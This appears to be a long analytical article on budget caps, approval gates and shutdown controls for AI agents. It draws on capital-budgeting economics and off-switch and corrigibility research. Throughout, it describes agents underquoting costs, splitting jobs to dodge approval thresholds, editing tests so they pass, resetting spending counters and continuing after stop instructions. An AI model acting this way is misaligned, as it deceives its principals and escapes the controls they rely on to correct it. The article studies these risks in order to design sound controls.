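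A person watching one session would have the same problem. But someone watching the company's total could have seen within weeks that it was rising too quickly, because a yearly budget runs out slowly enough for people to react. Uber kept spending after the money ran out, so its budget worked as a forecast, not a hard cap. That may have been the right choice if the engineers' extra work was worth more than it cost, but the published figures don't measure the value of that work.

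## Which safety risks does each design leave open?

The DN42 scan and the accounting agent did their damage by spending money, but an agent can also do serious damage while spending almost nothing. At the invented prices from the worked bill, a $40 cap would allow a 100-token call that deletes a customer database, because the call costs only 0.3 cents. The same cap would stop a research agent that makes 2,000 requests, each with 200,000 tokens of cached history, because they cost almost $300 in total, even if the agent had only read web pages.

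### Separate limits for money and actions

A cap checked between requests can also take effect too late, because one reply can contain several tool calls. In an example from tianpan.co's *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped*, a cap halts an agent that has already booked a flight, emailed the confirmation and closed the support ticket. Reserving money before each request wouldn't prevent this, because the reservation covers the model's reply, not what the tools then do.

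The post proposes a second account for actions, which ranks them by how hard they are to undo:

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Free | Reasoning without tools, reading, trial queries |
| Cheap | Changes the agent can undo, messages to a test channel |
| Expensive | Changes to official records, messages to customers, payments |
| One-way | Deleting a record that has no copy, an email someone has read |

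With this second account, the software could block an email to a customer even with most of the token budget left, and allow a harmless search after 99% of it was used. The post includes no data, and a count of one-way actions would be a rough measure of harm, because one deletion can remove a single row or a whole database, and a command that is harmless in a test folder can be disastrous on a live system.

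The limits for the library migration could therefore specify which systems the agent can access, as well as which actions it can take. The agent might edit and test a copy of the code but have no access to the live database, however much of its $40 budget is left. Anthropic's study of tool calls found that irreversible actions were rare, so requiring approval only for those would add few requests. Somebody still has to decide which actions need approval, and the DN42 operator's approval rule didn't cover renting servers.

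Both designs leave open the risk of a destructive action, such as a deletion, unless the developer also limits which actions the agent can take. Approving a $40 budget doesn't restrict what the agent may spend it on. A developer who watches the run can stop waste that builds up over minutes, but a deletion may finish before they have read the command.

### An estimate from a party with a stake

An estimate-then-approve budget has another weakness if approval depends on the agent's own estimate, because an agent that favoured getting its jobs approved could misstate the cost.

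An agent that needs its budget approved in advance could quote too little. Suppose a developer wants a migration that is worth $70 to them but will cost $90. They would refuse an honest quote but accept one of $40. When that money runs out, the agent asks for another $50. Finishing is still worth $70, and the first $40 is gone either way, so the developer does better to pay. They end up spending $90 on a job worth $70. Approving each extra amount separately doesn't prevent the loss, because the second approval is reasonable given what the developer knows by then.

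An agent could also pad its quote, asking for $80 when it expects to need $40. The software returns unused money, but the agent may spend it all, since models in *EcoAgent-Bench* tended to spend more when they had larger budgets.

If jobs under $10 need no approval, an agent could split the migration into 400 jobs at 10 cents each. Every job would pass the check, and the developer would never see a request for $40.

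Models tend to underestimate their token use, but nobody has shown that they do it strategically. In the tests that found these underestimates, approval didn't depend on the forecasts, so the agent gained nothing from a low figure. Poor forecasting is a simpler explanation. A researcher could test for strategy by asking a model to estimate the same jobs twice, once with approval depending on the estimate and once without. If the estimates dropped to just below the limit only when approval depended on them, that would be evidence of strategic underestimation.

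When separate software makes the forecast, the agent doesn't control the figure directly but can still influence it. The trained predictor in *TokenCast*, for example, takes in a to-do list that the agent writes.

### How companies handle the same problem

Company headquarters face a similar problem with division managers, who know more about their projects and may want a bigger budget than those projects deserve. *The Capital Budgeting Process* (Harris and Raviv, 1996) explains common budgeting procedures as a response to this problem. In its model, the best procedure gives the manager an initial amount to spend. The manager can ask for more, but headquarters may then audit the project.

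A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Half of all jobs need $20 and half need $60. Only the agent knows which kind it has, and it always prefers more money, so if the principal believed every request, every agent would ask for $60. The principal instead gives each job an allowance *A* without questions. An agent can ask for more, and the principal audits a share *q* of those requests. After an audit, the agent gets $60 if the job needs it and nothing if the job needs only $20. Without an audit, the agent gets an amount *G*.

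An agent with a $20 job gains nothing on average by lying if

(1 − *q*) · *G* ≤ *A*

so the principal has to audit at least 1 − *A*/*G* of the requests.

| Allowance | Amount granted without an audit | Share of requests to audit |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $60 | 67% |
| $40 | $60 | 33% |
| $40 | $50 | 20% |

Raising the allowance to $40 halves the number of audits but gives every small job $20 more than it needs. Since half the jobs are small, that wastes an average of $10 per job, which is worthwhile only if an audit costs more than $60. Granting $50 instead of $60 cuts the audits further but leaves most large jobs $10 short. Harris and Raviv found that companies can invest too little when capital is productive and too much when it isn't.

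*Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) studies a more general case in which the manager wants to spend more than headquarters would like, but not without limit. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule lets the manager spend freely up to a threshold and request an audit to go beyond it. Auditing everyone is never best, however cheap audits are. Auditing large requests also keeps managers with small projects from passing them off as large ones. For the migration, this would mean allowing up to $40 without an audit and auditing any request for more.

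When audits cost more, it can be better to check only medium-sized requests, but then headquarters must stick to spending decisions that look wasteful once it has the facts. If it can't commit to that, the threshold rule is the best form of auditing. A developer who decides each request on its merits is in much the same position as a headquarters that can't commit.

In standard models of budgeting, refusing some good projects can also discourage padding (Arya, Fellingham and colleagues, 2000). A developer who refused every quote above $40 would lose some jobs that cost $50 and are worth $60, but an agent with a $30 job would gain nothing by quoting $50.

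These models fit AI agents only partly. They assume an audit can reveal the true cost of a job, but nobody can look up what a migration should cost. Costs vary so much between runs of the same task that a job quoted at $40 may cost $80 through bad luck, even if the estimate was honest. A principal would need to compare many quotes with actual costs to detect a bias. The models also assume that the manager values a larger budget and cares about losing it. A language model may or may not behave as if it has these preferences, depending on its training and instructions.

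### Splitting a job into small ones

An agent can get around a per-job threshold by splitting a large job into smaller ones, so the principal also needs to limit the total. *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (Malenko, 2018) extends the problem to a manager who receives many projects over time. Under certain conditions, headquarters does best to give the manager a spending account and refill it at a steady rate. The manager pays for small projects from the account and sends large ones to headquarters, which audits them and pays the full cost, even if the account could have covered it.

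The account gives the manager a reason to be careful, since money spent today isn't available tomorrow. It would also limit how much an agent could spend by splitting work into small jobs. If the migration agent drew on an account of $15 a week, its 10-cent jobs would empty the account after 150 files, and it would have to ask before continuing. The account would also count jobs spread over several turns, whereas fal's safety cap covers only one turn at a time.

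The audit threshold also explains why a large balance shouldn't be enough for approval. An agent with $200 in its account may be able to afford a $150 job, but the principal would lose more from a bad $150 decision than from a bad 10-cent one.

### Learning to avoid interruptions

A run-until-stopped design depends on the agent not interfering with the means of stopping it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows how a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, could learn to avoid interruptions without anyone intending it.

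In one example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which matters more to the owner. It rains half the time. When it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot earns nothing for that trip. Ignoring travel time, the average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but the interruptions made sorting the more rewarding job.

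Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary takeover of the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its environment. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again.

Whether this works depends on the learning method. Two common methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of an action from the reward *r* it earns and the value *Q* of what comes next, discounted by a factor *γ*:

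- Q-learning uses *r* + *γ* · (the value of the best next action)
- Sarsa uses *r* + *γ* · (the value of the next action actually taken)

If a person shuts the robot down outside, the action taken is the shutdown, worth 0, although the best action was to carry a box, worth 1. Ignoring the discount, Sarsa values going outside at 0.5, so the robot stays in, while Q-learning values it at 1, so the robot goes out. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it learns from the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

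The proof requires some interruptions to fail early in learning, because an agent that is always stopped at the same point never learns what happens after it. The chance that an interruption works can then rise towards certainty. A hard spending cap that always works from the start doesn't meet this condition.

A language model usually doesn't learn during a run, so this kind of bias would more likely arise when a company trains it on earlier runs. If the company counts every run that hits a cap as a failure, training rewards any behavior that avoids hitting the cap. The model could learn to work more efficiently, but it could also learn to finish early and carelessly or to interfere with the cap.

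Approval gates could create the same bias toward low quotes. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for a finished job and 0 otherwise, and always finishes approved jobs. If the principal refuses half of all quotes above $40 but none below, the agent would average 0.5 for high quotes and 1 for low ones. Training could then produce low quotes without the agent planning to deceive anyone.

Safe interruptibility can also leave half-finished code broken when the money runs out, because an agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to get the code working before then. Orseau and Armstrong raise this as an open problem for scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every day. They want an agent that prepares for the stop without resisting it, and suggest that this may need a completely different solution. A token countdown gives an agent the notice it would need to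 prepare, but it could also help an agent that had learned to avoid the stop.

### When deferring is worth more than acting

Another approach is to give the agent a reason to keep its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The agent can act without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off.

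Let *U* be the value of the action to the person, with switching off worth 0. Acting at once is worth E[*U*], the average of *U* over everything the agent considers possible. A perfectly rational person allows the action only when *U* is positive, so deferring to the person is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. This is at least as high as both E[*U*] and 0, because deferring replaces every negative value of *U* with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. If the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad, deferring is strictly better than acting at once or switching off.

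For example, the migration agent might propose deleting a folder of apparently unused files. With probability 0.8 the deletion is worth +10, and with probability 0.2 the company still needs the files and the deletion is worth −20.

| Who decides? | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts at once | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 | 4 |
| A perfect reviewer | 0.8 × 10 − 0 | 8 |
| A reviewer who blocks one bad case in four | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.75 × 20 | 5 |
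| A reviewer who approves half of all requests at random | 0.5 × 4 | 2 |

The agent gains from deferring only if the person's answer carries information about *U*. Random refusals are worse than no review. Deferring to the weak reviewer in the third row is still better than acting at once, but only because that reviewer approves every good case. If they also refused more than one good case in eight, the agent would do better to act without asking. In general, deferring on this action helps only if the reviewer is at least twice as likely to block a bad case as a good one.

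Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. A reviewer who blocked the same share of bad cases and approved every good one would raise the value from 4 to about 4.5, so asking would be worthwhile only if the reviewer's time were worth less than half a point. The original game subtracts nothing for human feedback, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) points out that its main results depend on this.

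Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake, and who allows the action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/*β*))

Here *β* is 0 for a perfect reviewer and grows as the reviewer's answers become more random. In the folder example, deferring is worth about 5.4 when *β* is 10 but 3.9 when *β* is 20, which is slightly less than the value of acting at once. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any pattern of beliefs and human mistakes.

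Making the agent more uncertain about what its principal wants gives it more reason to defer. But an agent that is too uncertain can't choose sensible actions to propose, and this loss of usefulness grows with the number of options. The best results come from an agent that is as uncertain as its knowledge warrants.

### When the agent knows more than the reviewer

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the agent knows, but a developer who answers a phone alert at two in the morning doesn't. Garber and colleagues show that when the person lacks some of the agent's information, even a perfectly rational person may do worse if the agent always asks.

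In their example, an agent has code to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the agent knows which system the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks without saying which code it has, the person should refuse on the old system and approve on the new one. The average value is then (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1. It rises to 1.75 if the agent runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code. Running old-system code on the new system does little harm, while running new-system code on the old system crashes the computer.

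If the request named the code, the person could approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, the person can make every decision with no loss of value. This supports putting the facts in an approval request. But they also found cases where allowing limited communication made the agent defer less often under the best strategy, so a slightly more informative prompt doesn't always give the agent more reason to ask.

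### Carey's objection

The reason to defer also depends on the agent having the right picture of what the person values. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when a programming error makes that picture wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the Off-Switch Game, in which an agent learns a person's goals by observing them.)

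In Carey's game, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value applies. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the agent's code turns the −50 into +54. The faulty agent is still unsure whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54, but both are better than 1.

Telling this agent to stop doesn't help, because it treats the instruction as evidence about which of the two values is correct, and continuing looks better under either. The error and the bad outcome coincide in 5% of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since the person can never gain more than 2, the game has a negative average value whatever they do.

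Carey then tries several repairs:

| Change to the agent | Result |
|---|---|
| Its code forces it to obey a shutdown instruction | The average value rises to 0.9 |
| The same, but it can avoid the state where the instruction works | The faulty agent avoids that state, and the average is negative again |
| It gets a large reward for shutting down | It shuts down even when it works correctly, so the value is 0 |
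| Shutting down pays as much as it expected from continuing | It accepts shutdown unless avoiding the button brings even a tiny gain |

The first two rows apply directly to spending limits. A hard cap resembles the forced shutdown, since it works whether or not the agent's judgement is sound. But it is reliable only if the agent can't get around it. With Docker's budget, for instance, an agent that could restart the server could clear its own count.

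Carey recommends a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even if the rest of the system has serious errors. The agent should also have no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks such a system could probably be described within the same framework, so he is objecting to relying on uncertainty alone.

### Replies to the objection

One reply is that Carey's agents break an assumption of the original result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, and they leave errors in the agent's model to future work. On this view, designers should make the agent uncertain enough to allow that its own account of human goals may be wrong. Carey answers that a designer would have to anticipate everything that might matter, and then write approximations with no serious bugs.

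Learning can also remove the uncertainty. Suppose the agent becomes 99% sure that deleting the folder is good. Acting is now worth 9.7 and letting a perfect reviewer decide is worth 9.9, so asking gains only 0.2, down from 4. Little is lost if the agent is right and stops asking, but if its confidence comes from a faulty model, it stops asking when it most needs correction. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person asks for chocolate, the AI could attribute the request to bias and ignore it.

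Other researchers try to make an agent accept shutdown regardless of how uncertain it is. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Paul Christiano's argument that training can reward deference and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown until deference becomes stable. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts shutdown, even if the agent was never trying to serve a person's interests. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) specifies a small set of rewards that guarantee deference in a version of the game where the agent and the person have different information.

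These proposals don't require the agent to be unsure in exactly the right way. But a proof about an agent with certain rewards applies to a real model only if training produces an agent that acts on those rewards, and a sign error could affect these rewards too. Current training doesn't reliably produce such agents. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that all seven models tested sometimes kept working after an instruction to stop, and that some did so when told their token budget was nearly gone.

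For now, the developer would do better to keep the controls where the agent can't change them. The agent's login could let it rent one test server but not edit the $40 cap, extend the server's 8:00 shutdown or create new login details. Those restrictions would hold even if the agent's estimate was wrong, its reviewer was asleep and its training had given it a reason to continue.

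## When is it better to ask first, and when to stop later?

Once the agent can't change the controls, the developer still has to decide what they should be. One way is to compare each design's expected cost, which is its average cost over many similar runs.

### A simple comparison

Let *p* be the chance that a run goes wrong and *L* the loss if nobody stops it. A reviewer who checks runs before they start catches a share *r* of the bad ones. If the agent starts without approval, somebody notices a bad run in time with probability *q*. By then the run has wasted money at rate *b* for time *t*.

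cost of asking first = review + delay + (1 − *r*)*pL*

cost of running = monitoring + *p*[*qbt* + (1 − *q*)*L*]

Suppose 5% of runs go wrong and lose $400 each. Review and delay together cost $8, and the reviewer catches 40% of bad runs. Monitoring costs $2 and catches 90% of them after an hour, at a spending rate of $20 an hour. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Design | Calculation | Expected cost per run |
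|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 8 + 0.6 × 0.05 × 400 | $20.00 |
| Run with monitoring | 2 + 0.05 × (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 400) | $4.90 |
| Run with monitoring and a $60 cap | 2 + 0.05 × (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60) | $3.20 |
| Run with monitoring, but the harm is immediate | 2 + 0.05 × 400 | $22.00 |

Letting the agent run is much cheaper when the loss builds up slowly, because stopping a bad run after an hour limits the waste to $20. Monitoring would then have to catch only about 11% of bad runs for letting the agent run to cost less than asking first.

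Some harm, such as a deleted database, is immediate. A spending cap doesn't prevent it, and nobody can notice in time to stop it, so *q* is 0. Asking then costs $2 less than running with monitoring. But monitoring doesn't help here, and without it, running costs $20, the same as asking. Asking is clearly better only when more is at stake. With a loss of $4,000, asking costs $128 and running without monitoring costs $200.

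For immediate harm, asking first is worthwhile if *rpL* is greater than the cost of the request. This depends heavily on how many bad runs the reviewer catches. If the reviewer caught only 13.6% of them, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked, the loss would have to exceed about $1,180 to justify an $8 request.

The agent could also decide for itself when to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that it should ask if its chance of being right is below

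1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error)

If a request costs $8 and a wrong action loses $400, asking first is better when the probability that the action is right is below 98%. This threshold assumes that the person always gives the right answer. If they catch only 40% of errors, asking prevents less harm and the threshold falls to 95%.

Models do not reliably follow this rule. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then let them act on it or pass the decision to a person. GPT-5-mini switched from mostly asking to mostly acting at about 53% accuracy, while two other models would have mostly asked even at 100%. Models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the conditions tested. When the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for asking, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 65% of the time. This rose to 87% when it was told the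 penalties and given more time to reason. Newer models exist, but these results are a reason to set the threshold in software.

### What the formula leaves out

The comparison leaves out good runs that a reviewer refuses or a cap stops early. In the example, the $60 cap saves $1.70 per run. If a good run is worth $100 and the cap permanently stops 3% of good runs, the cap loses $2.85 per run, so the principal would be better off without it.

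This loss can be easy to miss when the average cost is low. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, capped agents used 630 tokens per run and solved 53.5% of tasks, while agents without the cap used 10,088 and solved 73.5%. Each additional solved task took about 47,000 tokens. That is 40 times the average for a solved task under the cap, but it would cost only $1.42 even if every token were charged at the worked bill's output rate of $30 per million. A company that values a repaired bug at more than that should loosen the cap. On a second set of 18 tasks, the success rate was 63.0% when agents were allowed about one attempt, 70.8% with about two and 82.4% with about four.

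Spending figures alone can mislead in the same way. *APEX* (2026), which describes spending rules for agents that pay for online services, reports that the rules cut spending by 27.3%. But only 52.8% of requests succeeded, because the rules deliberately blocked those that exceeded the budget. Whether the saving was worthwhile depends on what the blocked requests were for.

If half of all runs need a second approval at $8, the average cost of asking rises by $4. Reviewers may also catch fewer bad runs as they tire. If the share they catch falls from 40% to 20%, asking costs $24 in the example, which is more than letting the agent run, even when the harm is immediate. In Turan's simulation, a reviewer who could handle 50 requests before tiring did best when the software sent them 72% of actions, compared with 64% for one who could handle 25.

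Asking a person can delay an agent by less than the full wait for an answer, because the agent may have other work to do. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) assign separate costs to notifying a person, getting an answer and waiting. They find that an agent with other work left can do better by asking early and continuing to work until the answer arrives. When several agents share one person, the best order for their questions depends on all the tasks together. In 864 simulated cases, a method that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules.

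Errors can also build on one another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this with

*T* = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

Here *T* is the average cost per action, *a* the share of actions without review, *c* the cost of a review, *h* the harm from an unreviewed action, and *β* how strongly errors compound. If *β* is 1.5 and the harm averages 30% of the review cost, the best policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. If the harm averages 80% of the review cost, that share falls to 8%. The model assumes that review prevents all harm, and the book acknowledges that nobody has estimated the model's parameters. The model still shows why full autonomy can be a mistake even when a single review costs more than the harm it prevents.

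### Approval only above a threshold

A principal can avoid most requests by approving only large or risky actions:

1. The principal sets a spending threshold and lists actions that always need approval.
2. Before each action, the software checks its projected cost and type.
3. If the action is below the threshold and not on the list, the agent goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the run waits for an answer.
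5. A yes covers that action only, and the threshold stays the same.

In an example from *Provable Authority* (2026), an agent with a $5,000 limit can pay an established supplier's $3,800 invoice. But a $50,000 proposal to a new supplier needs approval from the person who gave the agent its authority, and from a second person because it exceeds $25,000. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a $45,000 order goes to a manager both because it exceeds a $10,000 threshold and because it is irreversible. A third reason to ask, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that the agent's chance of success looks too low.

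The earlier formula suggests where to set the threshold. If a bad purchase loses its full price, asking is worthwhile above

cost of a request / (*r* × *p*)

If each approval request costs $8, 5% of purchases are bad, and the reviewer catches 40% of those, asking first saves money when a bad purchase would waste more than $400. This threshold is higher if the reviewer is less careful, because each request then prevents less waste.

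This design reduces approval fatigue and keeps small jobs moving, but losses from purchases below the threshold can add up. An agent could make a hundred bad $399 purchases without asking. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes that the coordinating software also start a review when costs accumulate or behaviour looks unusual. A cap on total spending would limit the loss even if that software missed the pattern.

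### An approved plan, then a capped run

A principal can also review the work as a whole, then let the agent carry it out:

1. The agent inspects the task and proposes a plan with a likely cost.
2. The principal corrects or approves the plan and sets a cap.
3. The agent works without further budget requests.
4. The software stops the run at the cap.

The review can catch a misunderstanding before it becomes expensive, and the cap limits the damage if the run goes wrong later. Suppose the plan in the earlier example also has a 1% chance of causing $4,000 of immediate harm, and the reviewer catches either problem 40% of the time.

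| Design | Expected cost per run |
|---|---|
| Approval only | $44.00 |
| Monitoring and a $60 cap only | $43.20 |
| Approval, monitoring and a $60 cap | $34.72 |

Using both approval and a cap is cheapest because each control reduces a different loss. If overspending were the only danger, the combination would cost $10.72, compared with $3.20 for the capped run alone, so the approval would cost more than it saved.

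People reject plans far more often than they reject commands, but nobody has measured how many bad plans they catch. The agent may also depart from an approved plan and still stay within the cap, unless its permissions prevent it.

### Money released in stages

For a long job, the software can release part of the budget at a time:

1. The principal approves a total and divides the job into stages, each with a test of progress.
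2. The software releases enough money for the first stage.
3. When the agent reports that the stage is finished, separate software runs the test.
4. If the test passes, the software releases the next amount.
5. If the test fails or the money runs out, the run pauses.

Staging limits how much an agent can spend without making progress. Suppose the migration agent has spent $20 when the test service fails at two in the morning. It then spends $17.64 an hour on tokens until a limit stops it.

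| Token budget | Most it can waste by eight |
|---|---|
| $40, all available from the start | $20 |
| $120, all available from the start | $100 |
| $120, released $10 at a time | $10 |

A principal can therefore approve a large total budget without risking all of it on one fault. The tests can also run overnight without anyone having to answer requests.

The design depends on good tests. If the agent receives money for each file it converts, it may convert files quickly and leave the difficult debugging until the end. If it can edit the tests, it can make them pass without fixing the code. Some useful work, such as finding the cause of a fault, may produce nothing measurable for hours, so the software could pause an agent that was close to a solution.

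### A cap that pauses the run and asks

Approval can also come when a run reaches its cap instead of before it starts, as in Anthropic's session budgets, which pause the run until someone raises the cap. The principal hears only about unusually expensive runs, and a good run that needs more money can continue. In the earlier example, permanently stopping 3% of good runs cost an average of $2.85 per run, more than the $1.70 the cap saved. If pausing them instead costs $40 each in review and delay, the average falls to $1.14, which makes the cap worthwhile.

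A run that pauses at its cap can still wait all night for a person to respond, and the agent may already have spent the whole cap on the wrong approach. Software could pause the run earlier if a forecast showed that it was unlikely to finish within budget. Neither the cap nor the forecast would stop an agent from causing serious harm with one cheap action.

### Agent Contracts

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes a single format for a task and its limits. It responds to cases like one from late 2025, in which two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill. The bill grew by about $178 an hour, slowly enough that a person could have limited the loss if anyone had been watching.

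A contract has seven parts. For the library migration, they might be:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Input (*I*) | The company's code and the names of the two libraries |
| Output (*O*) | Changed code that meets a minimum standard |
| Skills (*S*) | Editing files, running tests and renting one server |
| Resources (*R*) | $40 in tokens and up to 2,000 requests |
| Time (*T*) | 14 hours |
| Success criteria (*Φ*) | All tests pass and no file calls the old library |
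| Termination conditions (*Ψ*) | A limit runs out, the developer cancels, or an error makes the work impossible |

The contract starts as a draft. When someone activates it, the software reserves the resources and the agent begins. The contract then ends in one of four states: fulfilled, violated, expired, or terminated from outside.

Each success criterion has a weight, and the contract counts as fulfilled when the total weight of the criteria met reaches a threshold. The weights and threshold need to be set carefully, because if converting the files and passing the tests each counted for half and the threshold were 50%, the agent could fulfil the contract by converting the files into code that fails the tests.

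An agent can also issue contracts to other agents, as long as their budgets don't add up to more than its own. Ye and Tan suggest keeping 10% to 15% in reserve and returning unused money to a shared pool. With a $40 budget and a 10% reserve, two agents with equal shares would each get $18. If one finished after spending $10, the other could use the remaining $8.

Software outside the agent enforces the limits between actions, so an agent can exceed them somewhat, as with other hard caps. Ye and Tan report no violations of the budget-sharing rule in a test with 50 research topics, but that rule covers what agents receive, not what they use. One agent with a 40,000-token budget had used 56,000 by the time the software stopped it.

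The largest saving came from a test in which one agent wrote code and another reviewed it:

| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum rounds of revision | 6 | 3 |
| Token limit | none | 50,000 |
| Average tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Problems solved | 42 of 70 | 37 of 70 |

The contracts cut token use by 90%. The difference in success could be due to chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real drop. The token limit probably had little to do with the saving, because the average run with a contract used only 7% of the limit. The tighter limit on revisions and the budget reminders in the agents' instructions are more likely causes, but the test didn't measure their effects separately.

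A simple counter can enforce a cap without a contract, and in Khan's comparison one did as well as Agent Contracts at a tight cap. The contract format's main advantage is that it covers time, permissions and success criteria as well as spending. It doesn't yet specify when a person must approve something, and Ye and Tan leave that and staged milestones to future work. Activation would be a natural point for approval, because the draft contract already contains most of what a principal would want to check.

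### What official guidance recommends

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* gives the most detailed advice on spending. It recommends separate limits for each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day. The cycle limit catches a sudden loop, the task limit catches a job that grows too large, and the daily limit catches many ordinary jobs that add up. Software outside the agent should check all three before each call.

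AWS also recommends slowing agents down as they approach a daily budget and stopping individual runs that are clearly out of control. Halving the speed of a stuck agent halves what it wastes before someone notices, but slowing agents also delays useful work. People should approve changes that could raise costs for many runs, such as giving an agent an expensive tool or a more powerful model, because one such review could prevent more spending than hundreds of small approvals.

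For risky actions, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends asking for approval only when a person's judgement could change the outcome. AWS also warns that an agent can wait indefinitely if an approval request has no time limit or fallback. The right fallback depends on the action. For example, after an hour without an answer, an agent might continue editing a copy of the code, but it should not delete the original.

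Governments have focused more on which actions need approval and how to stop agents than on how much agents spend. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond the limits that users set. It also advises keeping emergency stop controls on a system that the agent can't change. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems and override their output, though a tool for updating software libraries would probably not count as high-risk.

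A company could follow both this advice and AWS's, but it would still have to set a threshold based on its own costs. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) suggests setting separate budgets for money, risk and human attention. An agent with plenty of money left might still have to wait because its reviewers have no time or because the next action is too dangerous.

### Three decisions

In the overnight migration, when the agent asks matters more than whether it asks. Suppose a night's delay costs the company $100, and there is a 10% chance that the test service fails at two. An unlimited run wastes an average of $11.80, including the rented server. A $40 cap lowers that average to $3.20, because a failure can then waste only $20 in tokens and $12 on the server. Asking at 6:20, after the developer has left, costs far more than either average loss.

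Before leaving at 6:05, the developer could spend a minute checking the plan and approve up to $120 in $10 stages. The average waste would be at most $2.20, and the agent would be less likely to run out of money before morning.

An agent can complete a purchase before anyone has time to stop it, so monitoring does little to prevent mistakes. Whether the agent should ask first depends on how much the principal could lose, which may be much less than the price. Suppose answering a request costs $1 of the principal's time, 10% of the agent's purchases are mistakes, and the principal catches 40% of them. Asking about a $199 item that can't be returned prevents an average loss of $7.96. If the principal can return it for $15, asking prevents an average loss of only 60 cents and isn't worth the interruption. The agent still needs a limit on total purchases, because small return costs add up.

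When the migration is finished, the company must put the new code into the live product. A fault would affect customers immediately, but the company may be able to undo the change. Suppose 5% of changes are faulty, a fault costs $20,000 if nobody catches it, and review costs $50 per change and catches 40% of faults. An automatic rollback, which restores the old version when error rates rise, costs $5 per change and limits the loss to $1,000 for 90% of faults.

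| Controls | Expected cost per change |
|---|---|
| None | $1,000 |
| Review only | $650 |
| Automatic rollback only | $150 |
| Review and automatic rollback | $142 |

Rollback saves much more than review here, and adding review saves only another $8. But rollback saves this much only if it works, so AWS recommends testing it every quarter. Rollback also can't recall an email or restore data that nobody copied. If the change deletes an old database table, the developer should make a copy first and approve the deletion separately.
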